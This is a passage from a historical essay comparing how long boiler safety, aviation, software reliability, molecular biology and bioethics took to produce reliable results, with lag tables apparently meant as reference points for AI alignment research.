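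### Laws, insurers and a code

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Boat owners paid the inspectors, and the law gave no criteria for an inspection. A much stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with water every year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks or splits without exploding. The law also required a locked safety valve and let inspectors license the engineers.

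Langlois and colleagues used explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers to test the effect of the 1838 and 1852 laws. Simple five-year averages of this rate are 0.044 for 1825–29, 0.0088 for 1847–51 and 0.0018 for 1856–60. The risk therefore fell by about 80 percent before there was an effective law, and by about 80 percent again soon afterwards. In their statistical model, the 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the explosion rate after 1852 was a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The 1852 law was probably only part of the reason, because pumps that kept feeding the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened, came into wide use in the years just before it.

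France didn't wait for accidents of its own. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes how the government regulated boilers from 1823, before any had exploded there, because it had learned of explosions in England and the United States. France had only about 200 steam engines, so the rules disturbed few owners, whereas Britain already had thousands. From 1828 a formula fixed the minimum thickness of the plates:

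t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre in diameter working at five atmospheres needed plates 10.2 millimetres thick.

The French relied on thick plates to allow for wear. British insurers, who from 1859 had to pay when a boiler exploded, relied more on regular inspection and charged more for old boilers. By the 1880s they covered about half of Britain's 100,000 boilers. Fressoz thinks that the French rules raised the minimum standard early, but that the insurers had far more resources to check what happened later.

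American factories could buy similar cover from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, but the federal government set no rules for how factory boilers were built. The company counted 170 explosions across the country in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that typical pressures rose from 30 pounds in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Inspectors had checked the boiler's exterior a month earlier, according to the New England Historical Society. Massachusetts soon adopted boiler rules, and in 1915 ASME published a national code over the objections of some manufacturers. By the early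 2000s every Canadian province and 49 American states had written parts of it into law. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, and although it is judging its own work, boiler explosions did become rare.

Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared this history with the spread of computers into dangerous machines. Engine builders had raised pressures faster than anybody learned how boilers fail, and she feared that software engineers were repeating the mistake. She thought computer-related accidents had been few so far because engineers were cautious about letting computers control anything critical, and that this caution was fading. The comparison holds for the gap between use and understanding, but not for the remedy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*,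 point out that engineers can build a mechanical part to withstand more stress than it will meet. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and engineers usually can't protect against those by adding a similar safety margin.

### Airliners

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated how often passengers on scheduled flights worldwide died in accidents or attacks.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
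|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and the last figure is about 39 times better than the first. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. Single years vary a great deal because there are so few crashes. In June 2025, for example, one Air India crash killed 260 people.

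Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, and accident investigation for much of the rest. In 1954, two planes of the first jet airliner model, the Comet, broke up in flight. British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the planes. Designers everywhere could use the result. Since 1951, international rules have directed investigators to look for causes and leave blame to others, which makes witnesses more willing to talk.

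Airlines also learned from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system for pilots to report their own errors, usually without penalty. It now receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

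### Predicting failures on paper

For some machines, even one accident is too many to learn from. Engineers therefore developed ways to look for failures before they happen.

The US military issued a procedure for failure modes and effects analysis in 1949. An engineer lists every part, works out each way it could fail, and traces what would happen next. The method is good at finding weak parts, but it usually treats one failure at a time, and many accidents happen only when several failures combine.

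Fault trees work in the other direction. The analyst starts with the accident and asks what combinations of events could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in about 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Suppose the accident is a boiler running dry unnoticed, and the chances below are for one year.

1. The accident needs low water and a failure to notice it.
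2. The water runs low if the pump stops (chance 0.01) or the feed pipe blocks (0.002). The chance of at least one of these is about 0.012.
3. Nobody notices if the gauge sticks (0.02) or the attendant is away (0.05). The chance of at least one of these is 0.069.
4. Both conditions have to hold, so the analyst multiplies 0.012 by 0.069 and gets about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,200.

Step 4 assumes that the two conditions are independent. If muddy water causes the blockage in the feed pipe and always clogs the gauge too, the chance rises to about 0.0027, or 1 in 370. In that case, the original tree's answer is less than a third of the correct figure, even though the tree contains every relevant part.

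In 1969 the Department of Defense made such analysis part of a general standard, MIL-STD-882, which required contractors to look for hazards throughout a system's design. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, estimated the risk from nuclear power stations by combining fault trees with diagrams of how an accident might unfold, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. The study estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation.

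In March 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, so WASH-1400's estimate implied only about a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown by that date. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but it strengthened earlier criticism that the study had understated its uncertainty. The study did much better at identifying the kind of accident to expect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while WASH-1400 found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Probabilistic assessment has proved more useful for comparing dangers than for stating how safe a plant is.

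In 2004, Nancy Leveson proposed a different model, in which accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Managers control operators, operators control machines, and each needs an accurate picture of what they control. At Three Mile Island, a lamp showed only that the system had told a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An analyst using Leveson's method would look for such misleading feedback at every level, including the regulator's. The method can cover software and management, which fault trees often leave out, but it doesn't produce probabilities. Studies of it mostly count the hazards that analysts find, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

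### What testing can show

Regulators want a catastrophic failure of any one critical aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Their guidance derives this target from past accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once in a million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, keeping to that overall rate means each can happen only once in a billion hours. Even then, any given one of these failures has about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the target reasonable, but they show that testing cannot confirm that software meets it.

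Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Let λ be its unknown failure rate, so the chance that it survives another t hours is e^(−λt). If we considered every value of λ equally plausible before the test, then after it our belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Low rates are now more plausible, but the test hasn't excluded higher ones. We get the overall chance of survival by averaging over all of them:

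P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 9 percent chance of another 10,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of another million. A 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years.

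Engineers have some basis for confidence in a program before they test it, since they know how they built it. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this and calculate how much prior confidence an engineer would need. Suppose she wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In their examples, she must already believe before the test that the odds are nearly even, so the test adds almost nothing.

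The other sources of confidence are not enough either. If we knew nothing about a company's methods beforehand, and they have produced a sufficiently reliable program all n times, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which is far too low. Installing several independently written versions of a program helps less than one might expect, because programs written by different people tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers only a description of the system, which may be wrong.

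Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure after 40 repairs was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 repairs, the expected time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

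Aviation regulators responded by asking software developers to follow good practice, without requiring them to demonstrate a failure rate. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of the British regulator who admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend so heavily on digital flight controls. The agency certified the aircraft anyway. Airliners in the A320 family have since flown hundreds of millions of hours, and their record suggests that the software was very good, though nobody could have shown this when the first one entered service in 1988.

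British nuclear regulators were more cautious. Their guidelines told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate backup. This is probably the better general solution because it requires less confidence in any one complicated component.

### Progress lost

A good safety record applies to a particular technology and the people who oversee it, and either can change. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died from them. Its predecessor had some of the same faulty software, but separate hardware locks blocked the beam when something went wrong. The manufacturer removed these locks and relied on the software. Yet its fault tree analysis, a method over twenty years old by then, left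 out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an early accident, the manufacturer changed a switch and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but the overdoses continued.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of a familiar aircraft. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Late in development, engineers made the software about four times as powerful. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, but did not mention the software in the pilots' manuals. The US regulator, the FAA, had handed much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led to a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated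 that without a fix there could be about 15 more such crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Less than five months after the first crash, a second killed 157 people in Ethiopia.

Aviation as a whole remained very safe throughout. The two 737 MAX crashes happened because Boeing and the FAA didn't apply precautions the industry had known for decades, such as not letting a single sensor control a critical system. A mature field therefore has to keep working to stay reliable, and the time it took to mature doesn't include that work.

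### Waiting for accidents

Much of the delay with boilers came after engineers knew enough to prevent many of the explosions. The Franklin Institute disproved the main wrong theories in about six years of experiments, without waiting for more steamboats to explode. According to the timeline in Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, uniform American specifications existed by 1889, sixteen years before the Brockton explosion. In each case lawmakers acted only when a disaster had made the public angry enough to outweigh the owners' objections. Some delay also came from failing to pass on information that somebody already had. In 1977 a valve stuck open at an Ohio reactor similar to the one at Three Mile Island, and the Ohio operators also cut back the cooling at first. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the operators at Three Mile Island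 never received a clear warning.

Other delays are harder to avoid. While failures are common, engineers learn something from each month of use. Once a fleet has only one fatal accident in several million flights, it may take millions more flights to reveal the next weakness, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula limits how much of that experience a shorter test can replace. Deliberate experiments save much more time while failures are common than after they become rare. Learning this way also requires that people survive the accidents and can try again, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for superintelligence.

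Later branches of safety engineering inherited methods from earlier ones. Britain's *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* made owners report every explosion to the government within 24 hours. According to Grace's Guide, when the British airship R.38 broke up in 1921, a letter to The Times recommended collecting data, as boiler engineers did, instead of reacting in panic. Fault trees spread from missiles to nuclear power in 13 years, and 12 of the 28 books in ASME's boiler code in the early 2000s dealt with nuclear plants. Aviation also seems to have matured somewhat faster than boilers, although it had far more government money and better science from the start. The older methods were least useful for software, because their assumptions about how things break no longer held.

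### The dates

Cryptography and computer security have fairly clear first key results. The closest equivalent for boilers is the Franklin Institute's 1836 report. The table also counts from when the technology arrived, because the comparable date for aviation is the first powered flight.

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin Institute report (1836) | First useful output: the 1852 steamboat law | 16 years |
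| Franklin Institute report (1836) | Reliable output: ASME's boiler code (1915) | 79 years |
| High-pressure engines (about 1800) | Reliable output: ASME's boiler code (1915) | About 115 years |
| Wright brothers' flight (1903) | Reliable output: under one passenger death per million boardings (1988–97) | 85 to 94 years |
| A320 enters service (1988) | Proof before use that complex flight software fails less than once in a billion hours | Not reached by late 2026, at least 38 years |

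The aviation figure depends on how safe an airliner has to be to count as reliable. Millions of people were already flying in the 1960s, and using Apollo Research's date of about 1960 for mature aviation standards would give 57 years. The boiler date is also on the early side, since ASME kept revising the code and states took decades to adopt it. The last row is censored, and its end point is stricter than the others because it requires proof of reliability in advance, while boilers and airliners were judged reliable from their record in use.

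## Molecular biology: from the double helix to recombinant products

Molecular biologists could not get bacteria to make a human hormone until they knew what genes were made of, how cells read them and how to move them between organisms. Engineers, by contrast, built boilers and aircraft long before they understood how these would fail. Molecular biology is therefore a good test of how long it takes to turn understanding into a product. Regulators approved the field's first medicine, human insulin made by bacteria, in 1982.

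### Warren Weaver's bet

In 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver joined the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to run its natural sciences division. He asked why people seemed to know "so much more about atoms than we do about men", and thought the tools of physics and chemistry could explain living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he led a programme based on this idea from 1933 to 1951. He first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology".

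FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, estimates that the field received about 80 percent of the division's budget for roughly two decades. In the first five years, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked. *A report on scientific branch creation* adds that scientists who moved into the field in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble. By 1965, 15 of the 18 Nobel prizes for molecular biology had gone to people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades earlier.

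Those figures are weak evidence of what Weaver's money achieved. They cover only Nobel winners, some of whom would probably have succeeded anyway, and leave out grantees who discovered little. FreakTakes also tells the story to persuade today's philanthropists to make similar bets. The figures are more useful as a measure of the lag between funding and recognition. Even with a patient funder and very able researchers, about 20 years usually passed between the grant and the prize, although part of that was the Nobel committees' delay.

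The year 1938 is a debatable founding date, because Weaver was naming work he was already funding. Rhoads, in *History of Molecular Biology*, describes the early field as an ideal rather than a coherent discipline. Infoplease's entry *molecular biology* credits W. T. Astbury with first using the term in its present sense, in 1950.

### The genetic code

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genes. It has two strands, each a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so each strand determines the other. This explained how a cell can copy its genes, but not how it uses them to make proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so some code had to connect four letters with 20 amino acids. Sequences of two letters allow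 only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, while sequences of three allow 64.

In 1957 Crick and two colleagues proposed an elegant reason why the 64 possible triplets of bases might code for exactly 20 amino acids. They supposed that the triplets follow one another without gaps, and that a cell can never misread them by starting at the wrong base. AAA then cannot code for an amino acid, because a cell could not tell where each triplet begins in a long row of As. Ruling out the four triplets of this kind leaves 60. These fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which repeating any one triplet and shifting the starting point produces the other two. Only one triplet in each group can therefore code for an amino acid, which gives 20.

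The argument was ingenious and convincing, but a simple experiment in 1961 showed that it was wrong. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial message, made of one letter repeated many times, to an extract of bacteria. The extract produced a chain of a single amino acid, so a word that Crick had ruled out did stand for an amino acid. By 1966 experimenters had worked out all 64 words and found that most amino acids had more than one.

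### How bacteria make insulin

People with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle since the 1920s. To make the human version in bacteria, researchers in 1978 combined discoveries from more than two decades:

1. They needed the order of the amino acids in insulin. As Genetics Unzipped's *From insulin to Humulin* explains, Fred Sanger had worked out its structure by 1955. It has 51 amino acids in two chains.
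2. They used the genetic code (1966) in reverse to write a DNA sequence for each chain, then built the DNA chemically.
3. They cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. This required a restriction enzyme (1970), a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. One such enzyme, EcoRI, recognises GAATTC and cuts the two strands at different points, leaving four unpaired letters, AATT, on each end.
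4. They mixed the new gene with the plasmid. The unpaired letters on matching ends stuck together, and another protein, DNA ligase (1967), sealed the joints.
5. They treated bacteria with calcium, which makes them take up DNA (1970).
6. They added an antibiotic. The plasmid also carried a gene for resistance, so only bacteria that had taken it up survived. Each survivor grew into a colony of identical copies, or clones.
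7. The bacteria then had to express the gene, meaning read it and make the protein. The researchers had attached it to a bacterial gene, so each insulin chain came out joined to a bacterial protein. According to Diabetes on the Net, they cut the chains free with cyanogen bromide and joined them to each other.

Restriction enzymes, the essential tool for manufacturing human proteins, were a particularly indirect result of 18 years of research on how bacteria resist viruses. *Looking Back*, a history of enzymes, traces them to 1952, when Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani noticed that viruses from one strain of bacteria grew poorly in another. In the early 1960s Werner Arber proposed that bacteria defend themselves by cutting up foreign DNA. Matthew Meselson isolated the first such enzyme in 1968, but it did not cut at a fixed place. In 1970 Hamilton Smith found one that did.

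### The last missing piece

The idea of recombinant products came before the methods to make them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a 1969 proposal by Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, to join genes from different organisms and mass-produce substances such as human hormones.

Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, wanted to isolate the genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, recalls that in May 1972 his laboratory began breaking plasmids apart with a mechanical stirrer and putting the pieces into bacteria. The stirrer broke the DNA at random, and the attempt failed. In November, at a conference in Hawaii, he met Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, whose laboratory had purified the enzyme EcoRI. That evening they planned a joint experiment that used EcoRI but otherwise largely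 followed the strategy that had failed earlier that year. They started soon after New Year and had cloned a resistance gene by March 1973.

Better communication would have saved Cohen some time, because Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory down the hall from Cohen's department, was already joining DNA with EcoRI in the spring of 1972. But it would have saved him only months, and the wait for a suitable enzyme had lasted years.

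Later in 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied it and made RNA from it, the first step in expressing a gene. The idea that bacteria could manufacture animal proteins now looked realistic.

### From a cloned gene to a medicine

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. Its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope hospital first tried to make somatostatin, a much smaller hormone than insulin, and announced success in December 1977. They produced insulin in August 1978. In Time's contemporary report, *With a little help from E. coli*, a diabetes specialist at City of Hope suggested that the insulin might reach pharmacies in two to five years, and it did so in four. Experts may forecast quite well when most of the remaining work is development, even though Kahneman's textbook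 team could not.

The drug company Eli Lilly developed the process for large-scale production. The first clinical trial, on 17 volunteers in London, took place in July 1980, according to *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product in October 1982. Miller (2019) reports in *Record-Time FDA Approval of Human Insulin In 1982* that the review took five months, two years less than the average. Miller led the FDA's review team, so he is a well-informed source but not a neutral one.

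Insulin was also an unusually easy first product. Doctors had known for sixty years what it did and how to use it, so Lilly only had to show that bacteria could make the same substance safely. According to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*, human insulin was never more effective than animal insulin, though it caused fewer allergic reactions. Junod (2007), the FDA's historian, wrote that human insulin had almost completely replaced animal insulin by its 25th anniversary.

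### Whether caution slowed the field

Biologists worried about this technology before it worked. In 1971 Mertz told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer, and she and Berg dropped the plan. Yi thinks Mertz might otherwise have been the first to clone a gene. But twelve years before Yi, Cohen had written that inserting extra DNA into Mertz's plasmid disrupted a gene it needed to copy itself in bacteria, which would have made success unlikely. Cohen is a named inventor on the technique's patents, so he has a stake in who gets the credit.

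In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a voluntary pause in two kinds of experiment. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions, which the US National Institutes of Health turned into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required the highest level of laboratory containment for cloning the natural human insulin gene. This requirement hampered a Harvard team competing with Boyer, who avoided it by commissioning an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

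The pause lasted about seven months and did not affect most experiments, and Genentech produced insulin two years after the guidelines appeared. Caution therefore probably delayed the first product by months rather than years, although nobody can know how fast an unrestricted race would have been. The delay was short partly because researchers had safer alternatives, such as frog DNA and artificial genes. A field without such alternatives might lose much more time. Researchers also did not always follow the precautions. In 1977 a researcher at Boyer's university cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that had not yet been certified, and his colleagues kept working with the clones for weeks after they learned of the breach.

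### Which lag to compare

Regulators approved recombinant insulin 44 years after Weaver named molecular biology, 29 years after the discovery of the double helix and nine years after the first gene was cloned. The 29 years from the double helix are close to the 28 that Cockburn and Henderson found typical for important drugs, but which of the three intervals to compare with another field depends on what that field's researchers already know.

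Nine years is a reasonable comparison for an agenda that has a working method and mainly needs to develop it. Twenty-nine years is a better comparison for an agenda that has found its central result but not a way to use it. A theoretical alignment agenda, such as a search for the theory of generalization that Pachocki considers missing, has neither a working method nor a central result. It most resembles molecular biology in 1938, when the field had a name, funding and researchers who believed an explanation existed.

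These 44 years are not a forecast. Weaver's grantees were trying to understand life, and researchers aiming at a particular product might have reached it sooner. On the other hand, the grantees could borrow mature tools from physics and chemistry, and we remember 1938 only because the double helix followed. No one working then could have known that the central result was 15 years away, or that it would come at all.

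### Later technologies

Three important newer techniques took at least as long to produce medicines as the nine years recombinant DNA took, which suggests that experience with recombinant DNA did not make later biology faster.

In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein fused antibody-producing mouse cells with cancer cells, which divide indefinitely. The hybrids could make unlimited amounts of a single antibody, known as a monoclonal antibody. In 1986, 11 years later, the FDA approved the first such drug, which stops patients from rejecting transplanted kidneys. But patients' immune systems often attacked these antibodies because they were mouse proteins. Researchers learned to replace much of the mouse protein with human protein, and in 1997 the FDA approved the first monoclonal antibody for cancer.

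Gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients working genes, took longer. Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin discussed the possibility in *Science* in 1972, and the first approved trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune disorder. She also took a conventional drug, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene had helped. In 1999 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers gave him a gene carried by a modified virus. From 2002 several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the treatment had switched on a gene that promotes cancer. Researchers had to find safer ways to deliver genes. Europe approved a gene therapy in 2012, but hardly anybody bought it and its maker withdrew it. The FDA approved its first gene therapies only in 2017, 27 years after the first trial.

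CRISPR is a method for cutting DNA at almost any chosen place. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to direct a bacterial protein to a target with a short piece of RNA. British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in November 2023, 11 years later. That was much faster than gene therapy, partly because doctors had already learned from gene therapy how to remove a patient's blood-forming cells, alter them and put them back. The treatment also depended on discoveries made without CRISPR. Linus Pauling, one of Weaver's grantees, had traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, and in 2008 researchers identified the gene that the treatment would later switch off.

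These lags show no sign of getting steadily shorter. The novelty of the treatment seems to have mattered more than the date. Bacteria were making a familiar drug within nine years, while gene therapists had to discover new dangers in patients and then learn how to avoid them.

### The dates

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver's programme begins (1933) | Human insulin approved (1982) | 49 years |
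| Weaver names the field (1938) | Human insulin approved (1982) | 44 years |
| Double helix (1953) | Human insulin approved (1982) | 29 years |
| First cloned gene (1973) | Human insulin approved (1982) | 9 years |
| First monoclonal antibodies (1975) | First approved antibody drug (1986) | 11 years |
| First approved gene therapy trial (1990) | First American approvals (2017) | 27 years |
| CRISPR method (2012) | First approved treatment (2023) | 11 years |

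For insulin, approval marks both the first useful output and reliable output, because the product had passed clinical trials and later replaced its predecessor. For monoclonal antibodies, 1986 marks only the first useful output, and 1997 is a better date for reliability, which gives a lag of 22 years. The gene therapy row starts from a trial in a patient, so its lag would be longer if it started from a laboratory result, as the cloning and CRISPR rows do.

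## Bioethics: from research scandals to a working discipline

Bioethics produces rules, courses and committees, and American institutions adopted them remarkably fast. The field is therefore good evidence of how quickly ideas can become institutions, but much weaker evidence of how quickly those institutions become effective.

### Codes and scandals

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment included ten rules for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent. Later codes copied the Nuremberg Code, but it had little effect in American hospitals, where many researchers thought it was meant for Nazis.

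In 1966, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 studies that he considered unethical, most of them by respected American researchers. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were.

New treatments also raised questions that medical training could not answer. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) describes how Belding Scribner of Seattle made long-term dialysis possible in the early 1960s. His centre had 17 places, and far more patients than that would die without one. He appointed a committee of a surgeon and several lay people, including a minister and a banker, who chose patients partly by their income, marital status and occupation. After a newspaper reported this, critics called the group the "God Committee".

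Scholars, many of them theologians or philosophers, began to work on such questions full time. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971.

In July 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had been recording the course of untreated syphilis in black men in Alabama since 1932. Penicillin had been the standard treatment since 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. They had published papers on the study for decades, and in 1969 a government panel had reviewed it and let it continue.

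Two years after the exposure, Congress passed the National Research Act. It required anyone seeking federal health money for research on people to get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks a study before it starts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Clinical Ethics*, some universities and hospitals had created such committees in the 1960s, so the law made an existing practice compulsory. The act also set up a commission to identify the principles behind ethical research. The commission finished its Belmont Report in 1978, and the government published it in April 1979. Federal agencies revised their rules to match the report in 1981, and many adopted a shared version, the Common Rule, in 1991.

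### How a review board applies the principles

The commission thought detailed codes often failed because their rules could conflict or be hard to interpret. *Read the Belmont Report*, the full text on the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) website, sets out three broader principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves if they can, and protecting them if they can't. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits, and minimizing possible harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

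A trial that began in 2005 shows how these principles work. Very premature babies need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and too little can kill them. Doctors usually kept the oxygen level in the blood between 85 and 95 percent of the maximum, without knowing which part of that range was best. The researchers assigned about 1,300 babies at random to the lower or the upper half. A board would consider the proposal roughly like this:

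1. It asks whether this is research at all. Both levels were ordinary care, but the researchers were assigning babies to them in order to learn something general, so the trial needs review.
2. Under respect for persons, the parents decide, because the babies can't. The consent form must give them what a reasonable volunteer would want to know, including the risks.
3. Under beneficence, the board checks that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as their aim allows. It considers how likely each harm is separately from how bad it would be, since a small rise in deaths may matter more than a large rise in eye damage.
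4. Under justice, the researchers must explain why they chose such vulnerable subjects. Here they can, because only premature babies have the problem. The board also checks that they aren't recruiting mainly poor families who are easy to reach.

Review boards approved the trial. About 20 percent of the babies in the lower group died, compared with 16 percent in the upper group, but severe eye disease was about half as common among the lower group's survivors. The HHS office that oversees the boards then objected to the consent form. The form had left out "reasonably foreseeable risks", including the possible differences in deaths and eye damage, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Many doctors and ethicists defended the trial because both levels were ordinary care. The office suspended its action while it defined "reasonably foreseeable",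 and was still finalising its guidance in January 2023. People can evidently accept all three principles and still disagree about what a consent form must say.

### The spread of courses and committees

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined bioethics for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk. Its adoption figures come from the historian Robert Baker. Of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey about ethics teaching, none required an ethics course and 15 taught no medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course.

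Hospital ethics committees, which advise on patient care and are separate from the boards that review research, spread even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds each found committees in 4.3 percent of them, and another survey found them in 60 percent by 1985. The surveys may not have covered the same kinds of hospital, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. But the growth was clearly real, since Aulisio reports that the share of all American hospitals with committees rose from about 1 percent in the early 1980s to over 90 percent in the late 1990s.

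### Why it spread so fast

Scandal best explains the 1974 law. No statute followed when Beecher reported 22 ethically questionable studies to other doctors, but Congress acted within two years of the Tuskegee study making the front page. Research scandals are a poor explanation for the hospital committees, because those dealt with ordinary patients.

Courts and government created most of the demand for hospital ethics committees. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the parents of Karen Quinlan, who had not regained consciousness after a drug overdose, to have her respirator removed. The court suggested that ethics committees could advise on such cases, but few hospitals set one up. In 1983 a presidential commission endorsed the committees and published a model law. The federal government was also trying to force hospitals to treat severely disabled newborns. Associations of hospitals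 and paediatricians backed committees as an alternative to federal investigators, which gave hospitals a strong reason to create them.

Hoffmann (1993), in *Evaluating Ethics Committees*, puts more weight on nurses, social workers and doctors who wanted a better way to handle hard cases. This demand may explain why the first committees appeared, but outside pressure explains the timing better, because staff had faced such cases for years before 1983.

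Philanthropists had paid for people who could meet this demand. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent 10 to 20 million dollars on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had backed molecular biology decades earlier, helped start the Hastings Center. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Tom Beauchamp, an early recruit there, was the main author of the Belmont Report and co-wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, teachers used that book because doctors had not written a rival. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, but he also thinks the funders were lucky.

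Baker argues that doctors lost control of medical ethics because the American Medical Association, from 1903 through the 1970s, left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. Legislators and judges who wanted authoritative advice therefore had to look outside the profession. Baker's best evidence is Europe, where doctors had the same new technologies but kept their authority. The Dutch medical association negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and the British health service quietly restricted dialysis to younger patients. Bioethicists had no major part in either decision.

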